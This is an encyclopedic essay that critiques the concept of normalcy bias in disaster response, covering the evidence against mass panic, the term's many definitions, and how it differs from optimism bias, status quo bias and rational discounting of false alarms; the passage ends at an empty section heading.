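# Critiques of Normalcy Bias: The Panic Myth, Vague Definitions and Overlap with Other Biases

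## What normalcy bias is said to be

Normalcy bias, also called normality bias, is the supposed tendency to disbelieve or minimise signs of disaster by interpreting them as part of ordinary life. Emergency planners and popular writers use it to explain why people stay at home when officials tell them to leave, or why they keep no supplies in a town that floods. It is well documented that people often respond slowly to danger, but there is dispute over whether a distinct bias explains this, partly because writers have used the name for several quite different things.

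In October 2013 landslides hit Izu Oshima, an island south of Tokyo, several hours after the authorities had issued a landslide warning, but the warning did little for the local response. Much the same had happened at Hofu, in western Japan, in July 2009. The landslide engineer Osanai (2014) discussed both cases in *正常化の偏見と防災情報の有効性* ("Normalcy Bias and the Effectiveness of Disaster Information") and reported that over roughly five years only 1 to 2 per cent of the people who received such warnings evacuated, although the warnings effectively meant that their lives were in danger.

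According to the popular explanation, people calm themselves when something goes wrong by assuming that everything is fine. The Japanese Red Cross Society's *Be aware of gap between recognition and action to improve disaster preparedness* describes this as a stabilising function of the mind, useful because it stops people fretting over small things. In a disaster, the same habit delays evacuation and makes the damage worse. Popular accounts often add that 70 or 80 per cent of people show the bias.

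This seems plausible for the great majority who stayed at home. It fits Izu Oshima less well, because Osanai attributes the failure there to municipal staff who did not understand what a landslide warning meant.

### Where the term comes from

Researchers observed normalcy bias before it had that name. American sociologists had been studying reactions to warnings since the 1950s, and by the mid-1980s they regarded disbelief as the usual first response. In Japan, Mikami and Ikeda (1985), in *Human Response to Disasters*, confirmed earlier findings that people tend to fit danger signs into the routine of the day and to underestimate the chance of a disaster. They also listed six psychological conditions that shape what people do. Only two of these, recognising that the situation is serious and feeling that the danger is close, concern noticing the threat. The others include knowing what to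 do, expecting it to work, and weighing its drawbacks and rewards.

The English phrase was in circulation by 1988, when the sociologist E. L. Quarantelli, director of the Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware, used it in a paper for a joint Soviet-American meeting on crime and disasters. Quarantelli (1988), in *Some Legal and Criminal Implications of Research Findings*, explained that people at first give physical cues an everyday meaning, taking an explosion for a truck backfiring or an earthquake for heavy traffic. He referred to this as "what has been called the normalcy bias", which implies that someone else had coined the phrase, but he credited no one. It could have come from the United States or Japan. Disaster researchers from the two countries held a week-long conference in 1972 and met again in Tokyo in December 1980, with informal contact in between, according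 to Quarantelli (1982), *Development of Collaborative Japan-United States Socio-Behavioral Disaster Research*.

In Quarantelli's account, normalcy bias affects only how people first interpret an ambiguous noise or tremor. If the cues persist and point to a danger that is near and personal, people try to find out whether it is real, and then they act.

By 1994 the term had a wider meaning. Two Israeli reserve officers who had helped to coordinate services for victims of the Gulf War used it to mean underestimating the probability or extent of a disruption. They paired it with "abnormalcy bias", which meant underestimating how well victims can cope. Helpers and officials are most likely to make that second mistake, so the two terms together cover errors in managing a disaster as well as those made by the people caught in one.

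The Japanese phrase *seijoka no henken*, roughly "the prejudice of normalisation", is a translation of the English term. According to Osanai, it seems to have spread from around the start of the Heisei era in 1989, through Osamu Hiroi of the University of Tokyo and others. Hiroi used it to mean an unconscious tendency to think that one will be all right even if a disaster comes, or that one could not possibly be harmed. Osanai's own account is much broader and need not involve disasters. He describes a defence against stress in which a person comes to believe that an unpleasant situation is not real, such as when someone finds last year's clothes too tight and decides that they shrank in the wash.

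Two American journalists then introduced the idea to general readers. Amanda Ripley's *The Unthinkable* (2008) divided the response to disaster into denial, deliberation and a "decisive moment", and later accounts of normalcy bias included all three. David McRaney, in *You Are Not So Smart*, wrote that the bias appears whatever the scale of the problem, whether people have days of warning or only seconds. Writers on human extinction also use the term for the refusal to plan for or react to a disaster that has never happened before. They argue that a society used to small hazards treats them as the worst that can happen, and so builds on a flood plain once its defences have stopped the minor floods.

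The term is still used both narrowly and loosely. Takemoto and Taniguchi (2026), in *Relationship Between Disaster Prevention Weather Information and Residents' Awareness*, use it to mean underestimating threats, and call it a significant barrier to protective action in heavy rain. The University of Tsukuba's Covid-19 project, *Behavioral mechanism of people under emergency*, uses it more loosely, for ignoring or playing down any information that is inconvenient to oneself. The project planned to survey about 1,000 people to test whether the bias leads them to flout requests to stay at home, or to attack and discriminate against others.

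### What the one name covers

The table separates eight things that writers have called normalcy bias or treated as part of it. The invented examples show that each can occur without the others.

| What the name covers | What kind of thing it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking a disaster too unlikely | Belief | A resident thinks the slope behind the house cannot fail |
| Thinking a disaster too mild | Belief | A resident expects the flood but thinks it will stop at the doorstep |
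| Disbelieving a warning | Belief about a message | A resident knows that slopes fail but thinks the forecasters are wrong tonight |
| Milling | Group process | Neighbours ring each other to ask whether the siren is real |
| Staying although convinced | Choice | A father believes the warning and waits for his daughter to get home |
| Freezing | Bodily reaction | A passenger sees that the cabin is on fire and cannot move |
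| Failing to prepare | Choice, or no thought at all | A household near a fault line stores no water |
| Institutional neglect | Many people's choices, made within an organisation | A town hall receives a warning that nobody on duty understands |

The beliefs in the first three rows are the closest to what psychologists mean by a bias, a systematic error of judgement. But a person can be wrong about one of these things and right about another. Someone may know how often the river floods and have no idea how deep the water gets. Under Hiroi's definition, a person who thinks "I will be all right" may still be correct about the chance of the disaster itself.

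Milling means checking a warning with other people and sources before acting on it. Quarantelli (1984), in *People's Reactions to Emergency Warnings*, a talk to a conference on dam safety, explained that a message becomes a warning only when its recipients interpret it as one, usually together, so milling is more than hesitation. People look for rising water or smoke, ask relatives, and watch what the neighbours do. They are more likely to believe the warning if others act as if the danger is real than if others shrug. Planners tend instead to picture a warning as a stimulus that produces a response in a passive individual. The form of the message also matters. A radio station that reads out a warning and then returns to its usual programmes is less convincing than one that switches to emergency broadcasting. Listeners who take the return to usual programmes as a sign that nothing much is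 wrong are using evidence.

Milling can lead people to the wrong conclusion when everyone waits for someone else to move. A disaster-education text from Miyagi Prefecture, which the 2011 tsunami struck, calls this "majority-conformity bias" and defines it separately from normality bias and optimism bias. Popular accounts in English tend not to distinguish the three.

People who stay put may also believe the warning completely. In the same talk, Quarantelli gave several reasons for staying that involve no mistake about the hazard. Families wait in the danger zone until everyone has arrived because they prefer to leave together. Some people fear looters, and although this fear is usually unfounded, it isn't a mistake about the flood. Others have heard that there is danger but not what to do about it. Tourists and other strangers, by contrast, tend to leave at the first hint of trouble, often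 before any official suggests it. A defender of normalcy bias could answer that residents, unlike visitors, have a local idea of "normal" into which they can fit the signs. But residents have houses to guard and relatives to wait for, which could also explain why they stay.

The Japan Society of Civil Engineers nevertheless also uses the term for people who know they must evacuate but do not, even at the last moment. An explainer from the same society describes a different mechanism. Living under an unstable slope is uncomfortable to think about, and moving house is hard, so the mind automatically replaces "my house is in danger" with "my house is fine". The explainer treats this as a way of reducing cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with how one lives. If a survey asked residents whether they had thought they were in danger, those who knew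 they had to evacuate would say yes and those who had come to believe their house was fine would say no, yet both groups would count as cases of normalcy bias.

Freezing is different, because a person can freeze without having misjudged anything. One popular explanation is that the brain needs eight to ten seconds to take in something new, and longer under stress. Another is that people inherited a reflex from animals that escaped predators by keeping still. Gizmodo's *The Frozen Calm of Normalcy Bias* also reports a theory that people fail to act because they do not know how to deal with the situation. On this theory the problem is a lack of instruction, which drills might fix without changing how people judge the risk.

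It is odd that freezing is counted as normalcy bias. In the same paper that mentions the bias, Quarantelli wrote that the threat of disaster does not paralyse people, and that both passivity in the face of danger and panic are very rare. A small minority may be briefly at a loss after a sudden shock. He thought onlookers at a serious road accident were more likely to freeze than people in a community disaster.

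People fail to prepare before there is any warning to disbelieve. Quarantelli noted that most citizens live in the here and now and dismiss the thought of a future disaster, and that the low probability of disasters strongly reinforces this habit. This looks like the bias in the table's first row. But he also found that people who know they live near a fault line or a hazardous waste site still leave planning to the government because they think it is the government's job. Residents sometimes learn to prepare for hazards that keep coming back, such as river floods and hurricanes.

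An institution may not have a single mind that could be biased. *Normalcy Bias* (2026), an article on the website Resilience, applies the term to the performance of governments in connection with the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, and attributes dismissive behaviour in the face of overwhelming evidence to the same tendency. An official can underestimate a threat just as a householder can. But a government may also fail because nobody has clear responsibility or because its existing plan is for a different disease. At Izu Oshima, the staff apparently lacked the training to understand the information they had received.

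One mechanism is unlikely to produce all of these behaviours. A reflex that lasts seconds cannot account for twenty years without a flood plan, and a defence against unwelcome thoughts does not explain why people phone their relatives to ask about the danger. Popular reference accounts also equate normalcy bias with "analysis paralysis" (too much deliberation), the "ostrich effect" (refusing to look at bad news) and what first responders call "negative panic" (freezing), though these are different responses. An expectation that life will go on as usual may well lie behind the false beliefs and some of the failure to prepare, which is the best case for keeping a single name. But it does not explain the inaction of a passenger who knows that the cabin is on fire, and people who are milling and asking others about a threat have usually begun to doubt that expectation already.

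People do respond slowly to warnings, but the slowness alone cannot show that normalcy bias, one proposed explanation, is right. At least 98% of people who received Japan's landslide warnings did not evacuate, for example, and that figure does not show what they were thinking. Osanai suggests that some simply assumed a landslide could not really happen, while others, according to surveys after disasters, had some grounds for feeling safe because the slope had held in earlier heavy rain. *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias* (Yamori, 2009) doubts the first explanation more deeply, arguing that the bias is not strong while people are facing an alert and takes shape afterwards, as they try to make sense of what happened.

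## The evidence against mass panic and what it implies about underreaction

Sociologists reject the long-held popular belief that people overreact in disasters, which they call the panic myth. The belief shows up in films, where crowds trample each other on the way to the door, and in officials' plans for hysteria. The sociologists' case can seem to support normalcy bias, since people who rarely panic might seem to usually underreact. But some of the same sociologists also wanted to drop "panic" as a scientific term, and their reasons may count against "normalcy bias" as well.

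### What panic means and how often it happens

In *The Sociology of Panic*, Quarantelli (2001) sorted definitions of panic into two groups. The older group comes from everyday speech and equates panic with extreme and groundless fear. The word derives from the Greek god Pan, who was said to terrify people when nothing threatened them. The other group defines panic as flight in which people set aside even the strongest social norms, as when parents abandon young children to save themselves. Fear doesn't always lead to flight, so a person can panic in the first sense but not the second. People also need some hope of escape to flee, so miners in a collapsed pit who see no way out do not panic in the second sense.

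The best-known evidence for mass panic comes from the radio play *The War of the Worlds*, which the American network CBS broadcast on 30 October 1938 as news bulletins about a Martian invasion. In his 1940 book on the audience, Hadley Cantril blamed the panic on listeners who lacked "critical ability". Quarantelli objected that, on Cantril's own data, only 12 per cent of the audience believed the story at all. The book's stories of people fleeing wildly came from sensational newspaper reports, although readers could easily think they came from his survey.

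The 12 per cent is probably too low. Mawson (2005), in *Understanding Mass Panic and Other Collective Responses to Threat and Disaster*, puts the share of believers at 28 per cent. *Radio*, a report in Time on Cantril's research, gives 1.7 million believers among 6 million listeners, which works out to the same share. Quarantelli's number may come from a narrower finding in the trade magazine Broadcasting (1940), that 12 per cent of the people interviewed had listened from the beginning and still thought they were hearing news. People who tuned in late made the mistake much more often.

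Although more than a quarter of listeners believed the broadcast, the vast majority of those who were frightened did not flee, according to Mawson, but contacted relatives and friends. Most of those who did flee either had no family nearby or waited until the family had gathered. The audience may also have been small. The Library of Congress (2016) cites a telephone survey of 5,000 households that evening, in which only about 2 per cent had tuned in. Poynter's *Threatened by radio, newspapers exaggerated War of the Worlds panic* quotes Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow, who called the supposed panic "so tiny as to be practically immeasurable".

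A Swedish radio station later broadcast a fictitious news programme about an accident at the Barsebäck nuclear plant that sent radioactive clouds over the south of the country. Within an hour, other media were reporting widespread panic. Rosengren and two colleagues then surveyed a representative sample of 1,089 people. Quarantelli reports that fewer than 10 per cent had believed the broadcast at all, fewer than 1 per cent had done anything about it, and nobody had fled. Those who acted mostly rang or visited family and neighbours. This is better evidence than the Mars study because the researchers could compare the newspaper stories with what a cross-section of the public said they had done.

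Neither broadcast put anybody in danger, but the sociologist Norris Johnson studied two events that did. In May 1977, the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky caught fire with roughly 1,200 people in its Cabaret Room, and about 165 died. According to *Panic* (Clarke, 2002), customers lined up calmly at the two side exits after staff told them to leave. Some screamed, pushed and jumped over tables once smoke and flames came in, but they did not strike the people ahead of them in line or drag them aside. In December 1979, 11 people died in a crush at a concert by The Who in Cincinnati. About 8,000 people were waiting to get in, and about 25 fell when the doors opened. Others tried to form a cordon around them, but people further back did not know what had happened and kept pushing.

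The sociologist Lee Clarke asked Quarantelli how often he had come across panic. Quarantelli replied that the Disaster Research Center had carried out nearly 700 field studies, and that he would struggle to cite more than "a very few marginal instances". This is an expert's recollection rather than a count, and Clarke admits that without a full survey of disasters there is no statistical evidence that panic is rare.

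The 700 studies may also over-represent events in which panic is unlikely. In *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters*, Quarantelli (1993) wrote that panic requires a very sudden and direct threat to life in a confined space, a remaining chance of escape, and no prospect of help from others. He thought a nightclub or hotel fire was more likely to meet these conditions than a community-wide disaster.

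*Can We Agree on Panic?* (Aguirre, 2025) describes a case in a confined space. The researcher D. D. Smith happened to be in the Tower of London when a bomb exploded there in July 1974. Smith reported that 20 of the 80 people in the room panicked and another 20 acted confused. These figures are not very firm because they come from one person caught in the bombing, but they suggest that panic can be rare overall and still fairly common in a few settings.

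Aguirre accepts that panic flight seldom happens in disasters but would keep the concept of panic. He distinguishes five uses of the word: the psychiatric panic attack, mass hysteria (groups reporting symptoms that no one can confirm), flight from a threat, moral panic (a public demanding protection from people it thinks dangerous), and the general insecurity of societies facing hazards they cannot control. Few researchers have asked how one of these leads to another. Aguirre thinks they should, and suggests that a moral panic among the Puritans made the mass hysteria at Salem possible.

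In *Avoid All the Competitive Ones*, Kim, Song and Nie (June 2026) studied cooperation among adult students during a routine fire drill in a six-storey building outside Seoul. When the alarm sounded, the students left their rooms, took a lift down three floors and walked to an assembly point. The lift held at most 30 people, so students had chances to push in or give way. In questionnaires after the drill, they reported how much they had helped or yielded. They also answered questions about their general altruism, their willingness to help ("altruistic intent") and two kinds of competitiveness, one aimed at beating others at all costs ("excessive") and one at improving oneself ("desirable").

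Among the 124 people analysed, reported helping rose with altruistic intent and fell with excessive competitiveness. Kim and colleagues call altruistic intent the strongest predictor. It entered their model first and by itself accounted for about 24 per cent of the variation in reported helping. But in the final model, which used all four traits and accounted for 37 per cent, desirable competitiveness had a larger coefficient than altruistic intent (0.39 against 0.26). Desirable competitiveness also weakened the link between general altruism and reported helping.

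The drill cannot show whether people panic, because nobody was in danger and the helping was self-reported. The organisers had also advised close acquaintances not to leave together, whereas at the Supper Club people helped their friends and family first. The results show which people say they gave way in a drill, and they add little to the older evidence from real fires.

### Blaming the crowd

Clarke argues that the panic myth survives because it offers an easy explanation for complicated failures. Attributing deaths to panic blames the victims instead of the people who ran the venue. Anyone who says that the crowd in Cincinnati panicked can overlook that the building could not hold so many people waiting at once, that managers had not forecast the demand, and that there was no way to stop the crush once it began. When about 130 people died in a football "stampede" in Ghana in 2001, police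 had fired tear gas into a crowd of about 30,000 and the exits were locked.

Clarke does not extend this argument to normalcy bias, but it seems to fit some uses of the term. If the residents of Izu Oshima stayed at home because of a flaw in human psychology, nobody has to ask why municipal staff did not understand the landslide warning. But an explanation can be convenient for officials and still be true, so the argument from blame is not evidence about what the residents were thinking. It is a good reason to look at the exits, the staff and the wording of the warning before settling on psychology.

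### Calm responses and slow ones

Even if panic is as rare as Quarantelli thought, that does not mean people underreact, because staying calm may be the correct response. Almost everyone below the floors where the aircraft struck the World Trade Center in 2001 survived, which Clarke attributes largely to an orderly evacuation. In Sweden, the 90 per cent or more who did not believe the Barsebäck broadcast were right. If the plant really had leaked, the same disbelief in the same broadcast would have looked like a textbook case of normalcy bias.

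Drury, Carter and colleagues (2020) argue in *Public behaviour in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* that it is hard to judge during an emergency whether someone's fear is excessive enough to count as panic. It is easier to judge afterwards, but "panic" then no longer describes the person's state of mind and so cannot explain what they did. The same problem applies to fear that seems, in retrospect, to have been too weak.

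Press coverage of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami is a clear example of such labelling. Before the waves arrived, a ten-year-old girl on a hotel beach had a feeling that a tsunami was coming, and the tourists around her left for higher ground. Three days later, thousands of people on the coasts did much the same after a government warning, but no wave came. *Tsunami Risk Communication* (Sandman and Lanard, 2005) points out that the press found the first story inspiring and called the second one panic.

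The sociologists accept that slow response is a real problem, and had reported for decades that people initially disbelieve warnings. Clarke writes that if people at the Supper Club had felt some urgency sooner, more would have got out. Mawson notes that groups may delay their flight so long that it threatens their survival. According to Drury and colleagues, most sources suggest that people are more likely to die from ignoring danger or reacting too slowly than from overreacting. Critics of the panic myth therefore agree with believers in normalcy bias about much of the behaviour, and disagree mainly about what causes it.

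Quarantelli's position is harder to classify, because in his 1993 paper he also rejected a "passivity myth". He held that people who receive credible warnings seek safety, and that survivors begin search and rescue themselves, typically saving over 90 per cent of the people rescued. His claim about warnings seems to conflict with the tiny share of people who evacuated after Japan's landslide warnings. The two are consistent if residents did not find those warnings credible. But if researchers count a warning as credible only when people act on it, no evidence could show the claim to be false. They would have to measure credibility separately, for example by asking people what they thought of the message before anyone knew the outcome.

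Mawson offers a different cause for delay. He argues that people typically respond to danger by seeking out familiar people and places, rather than by fighting or fleeing, even when this means staying in danger or moving towards it. Some of the evidence that Aguirre reviews is consistent with this. At the Supper Club, members of larger groups were more likely to die, and one study found that they spent more time looking for each other, though the link between group size and death still has no conclusive explanation. When terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, people in work groups whose members knew and cared for one another took the longest to start leaving. Someone who goes back into a burning building to find his wife recognizes the danger, so normalcy bias does not explain his behavior.

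Drury and colleagues also look to group processes. In their view, people's response to signs of danger depends on what has happened locally before, whether the threat seems to concern "us", and whether they trust the source. These influences can also cause overreaction. In 2017, after a series of terrorist attacks in London, hundreds of people in Oxford Street fled from a noise that turned out to be harmless. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that normalcy bias is a fixed tendency to assume that all is well. A defender could reply that the attacks had changed what Londoners regarded as normal. That is plausible, but it would mean that the bias is not fixed and that recent experience explains much of the behaviour.

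### Whether the case against "panic" carries over

In his letter to Clarke, Quarantelli wrote that he no longer believed "panic" should be a social science concept, because it is "a label taken from popular discourse". In his 2001 article, he wrote that scholars have never agreed on what the word means. He also reported the argument that other concepts describe the same behaviour better, and that popular use gives a word no scientific standing. He did not apply these objections to normalcy bias, a phrase he had used himself, so extending them to it is an inference.

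Of the criticisms of "panic", the lack of an agreed meaning applies most easily to "normalcy bias", which writers have used at least as loosely. Other concepts, such as milling, can also explain some of the behavior attributed to normalcy bias. The objection that sociology took "panic" from everyday speech applies less well, because "normalcy bias" began as an academic term and later entered everyday speech.

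Sociologists could easily give up the word "panic" because they thought the behaviour hardly ever happened. Slow response to danger is common, so researchers who drop the name "normalcy bias" still have to explain why people respond slowly. Aguirre's approach to panic suggests a compromise in which researchers keep the familiar term as a heading, separate its uses and study how they are related. Studies of normalcy bias would then specify whether they are measuring a belief about the hazard, disbelief in a warning, or a delay in leaving.

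### How fear of panic can slow people down

The panic myth can itself cause slow responses. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) observed that people almost always attribute panic to the general public. They proposed that elites can also fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves, and gave examples including the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. They described their argument as "evocative, not definitive".

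An official who expects hysteria may withhold a warning, leaving the public with nothing to respond to. Or the official may issue the warning in a soothing tone, and people who then carry on as usual are taking the official at their word. Reassurance can also make later warnings less credible. Clarke's example is the US Army, whose representatives said that none of the chemical weapons it was destroying could escape into the environment. Mustard gas and sarin did escape, and the Army again said there was no danger. If a serious leak occurs, people may not believe the Army.

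Officials have their own reasons for softening a message. Sandman and Lanard (2003), in *Fear of Fear*, note that those who warn of a risk that comes to nothing often face criticism for frightening people. They call the alarm officials feel when they wrongly think the public is about to panic "panic panic". Fear of public panic is also why event stewards use code words to tell each other about a fire, according to *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies*.

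During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the utility's representatives did not tell the public, or even government officials, how serious it was. Clarke reports that they were trying to "ease the level of panic and concern". Officials also understood so little that they could hardly have given a clear warning. An editorial in The Washington Post recalled that the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had compared himself and the state's governor to "a couple of blind men". The utility's silence may have been one reason for their confusion.

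About an hour before the first waves of the 2004 tsunami, Thailand's meteorological department knew that a powerful earthquake had struck near Sumatra. Its staff discussed the possible effects at sea but issued no national warning. One of its seismologists told the Financial Times that if the department warned of a possible tsunami, "people will panic very much". Sandman and Lanard conclude that people died that day because officials believed the myth of panic, but accept that officials may also have feared embarrassment, damage to tourism and the loss of their jobs.

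Their fear for their jobs had some basis. According to *2004*, an account of the disaster, an official named Thammasaroj had warned of a tsunami in 1998. Villagers ran into the hills, causing traffic accidents, and tourists checked out of their hotels. When no wave came, furious tourism executives and government officials forced him into retirement. After that, his successors may have feared the tourist industry's reaction at least as much as a stampede. It is also unclear how much a bolder department could have achieved across the region. *Warning for the 26 December 2004 tsunamis* argues that it was unreasonable to expect an effective warning, given the knowledge and procedures of the time.

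More recently, in March 2011, the Japanese government delayed publishing forecasts of how radiation would spread from the Fukushima Daiichi plant, on the grounds that they might cause panic. It apologised that May. Tavori, Marciano and Adini (2026), in *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making*, cite this case in a review of 21 sources and conclude that belief in panic leads responders to delay warnings and withhold information. However, 13 of the sources were theoretical or conceptual, and only one tested whether people who believe in disaster myths prefer different responses from people who do not. Officials have sometimes kept quiet for fear of panic, but nobody has measured how often this happens or how much delay it causes.

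When warnings are withheld, normalcy bias is the wrong explanation for at least part of the delay. A tourist on a Thai beach who had heard no warning had none to disbelieve. Still, some people stood taking photographs as the water rose around them, which Sandman and Lanard attribute to denial or perhaps shock. Withheld warnings also cannot explain the inaction in Osanai's landslide cases, where warnings did go out.

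## Telling normalcy bias apart from optimism, status quo bias and reasonable doubt

When people stay at home despite a landslide warning, normalcy bias is only one possible reason. One resident may think that landslides happen to other people, which is optimism bias. Another may stay because staying is the default, which is status quo bias. A third may have heard so many false alarms that doubting this one is reasonable. An observer in the street could not tell these residents apart, and might say that all of them showed normalcy bias.

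### Optimism bias

Optimism bias means underestimating one's own risk, judged against the evidence or against the risk of comparable people. Weinstein (1980), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, asked 258 college students to compare their chances of 42 events, such as owning a home or getting lung cancer, with those of their classmates. On the whole, students thought themselves more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. Any one student might have been right, but students as a group should face average risk, so Weinstein took the pattern as a sign of bias.

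Harris and Hahn (2011) showed that people with no bias at all could produce the same pattern of apparent optimism. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with lung cancer, which about 6 per cent of people in the UK get. Suppose everyone knows their own future and rates their risk on the usual scale, from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely). The 6 per cent who will get the disease circle +3, and the other 94 per cent circle −1. The average is 0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76, which looks like optimism even though nobody is wrong. For the average to be zero, the 6 per cent would have to circle a number close to 16.

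Two other artefacts have the same effect. Small samples tend to include too few of the unlucky minority. People also tend to overestimate how common rare events are, and because most have reassuring evidence about themselves, they rate their own risk below that inflated average.

Rare good events offer a way to separate the artefacts from real optimism. An optimist should expect more than a fair share of them, whereas the artefacts make people look pessimistic. In a table that the journal reprinted in a *Correction* (2017), participants rated themselves more likely than others to own a home, which they thought 72 per cent of people did, but less likely to live past 90, which they thought 23 per cent did. In five studies that controlled for the artefacts, Harris and colleagues found no optimism. In two of them, participants overestimated the likelihood of severe outcomes relative to neutral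 ones, which is also hard to reconcile with normalcy bias, where people play down a disaster.

Defenders of the effect reply that the criticism covers only part of the research. *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* distinguishes people's optimism relative to others from their optimism relative to their actual risk, and looks for each in individuals as well as groups. The artefacts mainly affect group-level comparisons with other people. For example, if a reliable flood map gives a house a 2 per cent chance of flooding each year and its owner estimates 0.1 per cent, the rating scale does not explain the difference.

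*Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)* offers a different explanation, in which people do make a mistake, but it may not always be an optimistic one. In this account, people think about their own low chance of a rare event and forget that everyone else's is low too. More recently, *Risk perception and optimism during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* reported that people thought themselves less likely than others to catch the virus or pass it on, and found the same in new samples. Harris and Hahn's objection may also apply to these findings, since they too compare people's own risk with that of others.

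### Status quo bias

Status quo bias means preferring the current state or default option more than its merits justify. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire of hypothetical decisions. In one, the student had inherited money from a great-uncle and had to choose between investments. Some students read only that they had inherited a large sum. Others read that much of it was already in one of the investments and that moving it would cost almost nothing.

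Students tended to choose an option most often when it was the status quo, less often when the wording was neutral, and least often when another option was the status quo. In the versions with four choices, 17 of the 24 options followed this order. Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that if half the students picked an option under neutral wording, about 59 per cent would pick it as the status quo. They found similar inertia in a pension scheme for American teachers, where only 28 per cent of the members surveyed had ever changed how they split their contributions, though changing was free.

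Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's decisions in two preregistered experiments, each with a little over 300 Americans. They found the bias in every decision except the colour of a new car, which a buyer can change just by telling the dealer. In the other decisions, such as whether to leave a job, participants could have imagined drawbacks to changing that the question did not mention. The effect was strongest in a question about dividing a road-safety budget. Samuelson and Zeckhauser had acknowledged that a student might keep the existing budget because they assumed somebody had chosen it for a good reason. Some of the measured bias may therefore be sensible caution.

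A family that evacuates may have to move a frail grandparent at night and find somewhere to sleep, so staying does not in itself show status quo bias. The bias could still add to the reluctance these difficulties cause, even in someone who fully understands the danger. It should also keep people moving once an evacuation has begun, so hotel guests whom the staff are already leading uphill would tend to keep walking.

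### When doubting an alarm is reasonable

Rational discounting of warnings means giving a warning less weight because its record of false alarms or the cost of obeying it justifies doing so. Consider an invented town where the river floods on 1 per cent of nights with heavy rain. An alarm sounds on 95 per cent of the nights when a flood is coming and on 9 per cent of the safe nights. Out of 10,000 such nights, 100 bring a flood, and the alarm sounds on 95 of them. It also sounds on 891 of the 9,900 safe nights. A resident who hears it therefore faces a flood on 95 nights out of 986. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

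P(flood | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99) ≈ 0.096

The chance of a flood after an alarm is about 9.6 per cent, so a resident who says "it's probably nothing" is right. Whether to stay is a separate matter. Leaving pays when

P(flood | alarm) > cost of leaving / loss avoided by leaving

Staying is reasonable if the loss is 5 times the cost of leaving, as when a flood would ruin some carpets and leaving means a night in a hotel, because the threshold is then 20 per cent. It is a mistake if the loss is 1,000 times the cost because people could drown, which lowers the threshold to 0.1 per cent. When the alarm doesn't sound, the chance of a flood drops to about 0.06 per cent, and even a resident who could drown can reasonably stay in bed.

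Suppose a resident hears the alarm and puts the chance at 2 per cent. This is a serious underestimate, but it doesn't change the right choice in either case, because 2 per cent is still below the 20 per cent threshold and above the 0.1 per cent one. It matters only when the threshold lies between 2 and 9.6 per cent. If the loss is 20 times the cost, for example, the threshold is 5 per cent, and the underestimate leads someone who should leave to stay home. People can therefore underestimate a danger and still choose correctly, or stay when they should leave even though they haven't underestimated it.

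*Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* (Kinateder, Kuligowski and colleagues, 2015) describes building occupants as having to pick out signs of fire from irrelevant noise. They can detect a real fire, miss it, react to a false alarm or correctly ignore one. Someone who demands stronger evidence before reacting will miss more fires and run from fewer false alarms. An investigator who studies only real fires sees the misses but not the times when the same demand for evidence led people to correctly ignore a false alarm.

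### What would separate the accounts

The accounts differ in what they imply about people's beliefs, and in what would get people to move.

| Account | Estimate of own risk | Estimate of a similar neighbour's risk | What should change the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalcy bias | Too low | Too low | Signs too plain to pass for ordinary life |
| Optimism bias | Too low | About right | Evidence that one's own house is no safer than others |
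| Status quo bias | About right | About right | Making departure the default |
| Rational discounting | About right | About right | A more reliable alarm or a cheaper way to leave |

Some definitions of normalcy bias are hard to distinguish from optimism bias. In Hiroi's version, for example, a person expects to be all right even if disaster comes.

Normalcy bias and optimism bias both delay people by lowering their estimates of risk, so people who delay because of either bias should have seen little danger. The studies of the 2001 World Trade Center evacuation that Kinateder and colleagues review give this prediction mixed support. In a survey of 1,444 occupants, those who thought the situation was serious tended to leave sooner. In another study, of 240 occupants, high perceived risk predicted an early response, but low perceived risk did not predict a late one. In a third, of 803 people,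 believing that others were in danger of being killed had almost no direct link to delay. All of these people were recalling their beliefs after the towers had fallen.

A laboratory experiment could avoid that problem and test the accounts together. Participants would play residents of the invented town, with real money at stake, and would learn how often the river floods and how often the alarm is wrong. The experimenter would vary three things:

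- whether participants estimate the risk to their own house or to an identical one next door
- whether someone who does nothing stays put or leaves on a bus
- how reliable the alarm is and how much leaving costs

After each alarm, participants would estimate the chance of a flood and then choose whether to leave. Optimism bias would produce a gap between their estimates for the two houses. If they had status quo bias, changing the default would change their choices but not their estimates. People who rationally discounted the alarms would follow the threshold. Normalcy bias would lower the estimates for both houses.

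Poor arithmetic could obscure that last result. Many people neglect the base rate in such problems and would put the chance of a flood far above 9.6 per cent. A second group should therefore solve the same problem in a mundane setting, such as an alarm that detects faulty parts in a factory. Lower estimates for the flood than for the faulty parts would be evidence of a tendency to play down disaster in particular. The experimenter could also add a long run of quiet nights and tell participants that it has no bearing on the next one. Even so, an expectation that life will go on as usual should grow stronger.

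Normalcy bias and status quo bias could also act together. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that the pull of the status quo was weaker when people strongly preferred another option. If the same is true of evacuation, the default matters most to people who are nearly undecided. Suppose the real risk is 30 per cent and residents think it worth leaving if the risk is above 5 per cent. A resident who sees the risk clearly will leave whatever the default is. One whose normalcy bias lowers the estimate to 6 per cent has only a slight reason to go, and the effort of getting started may be enough to keep them at home, though neither bias would have done so alone.

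### Do false alarms make people stop responding?

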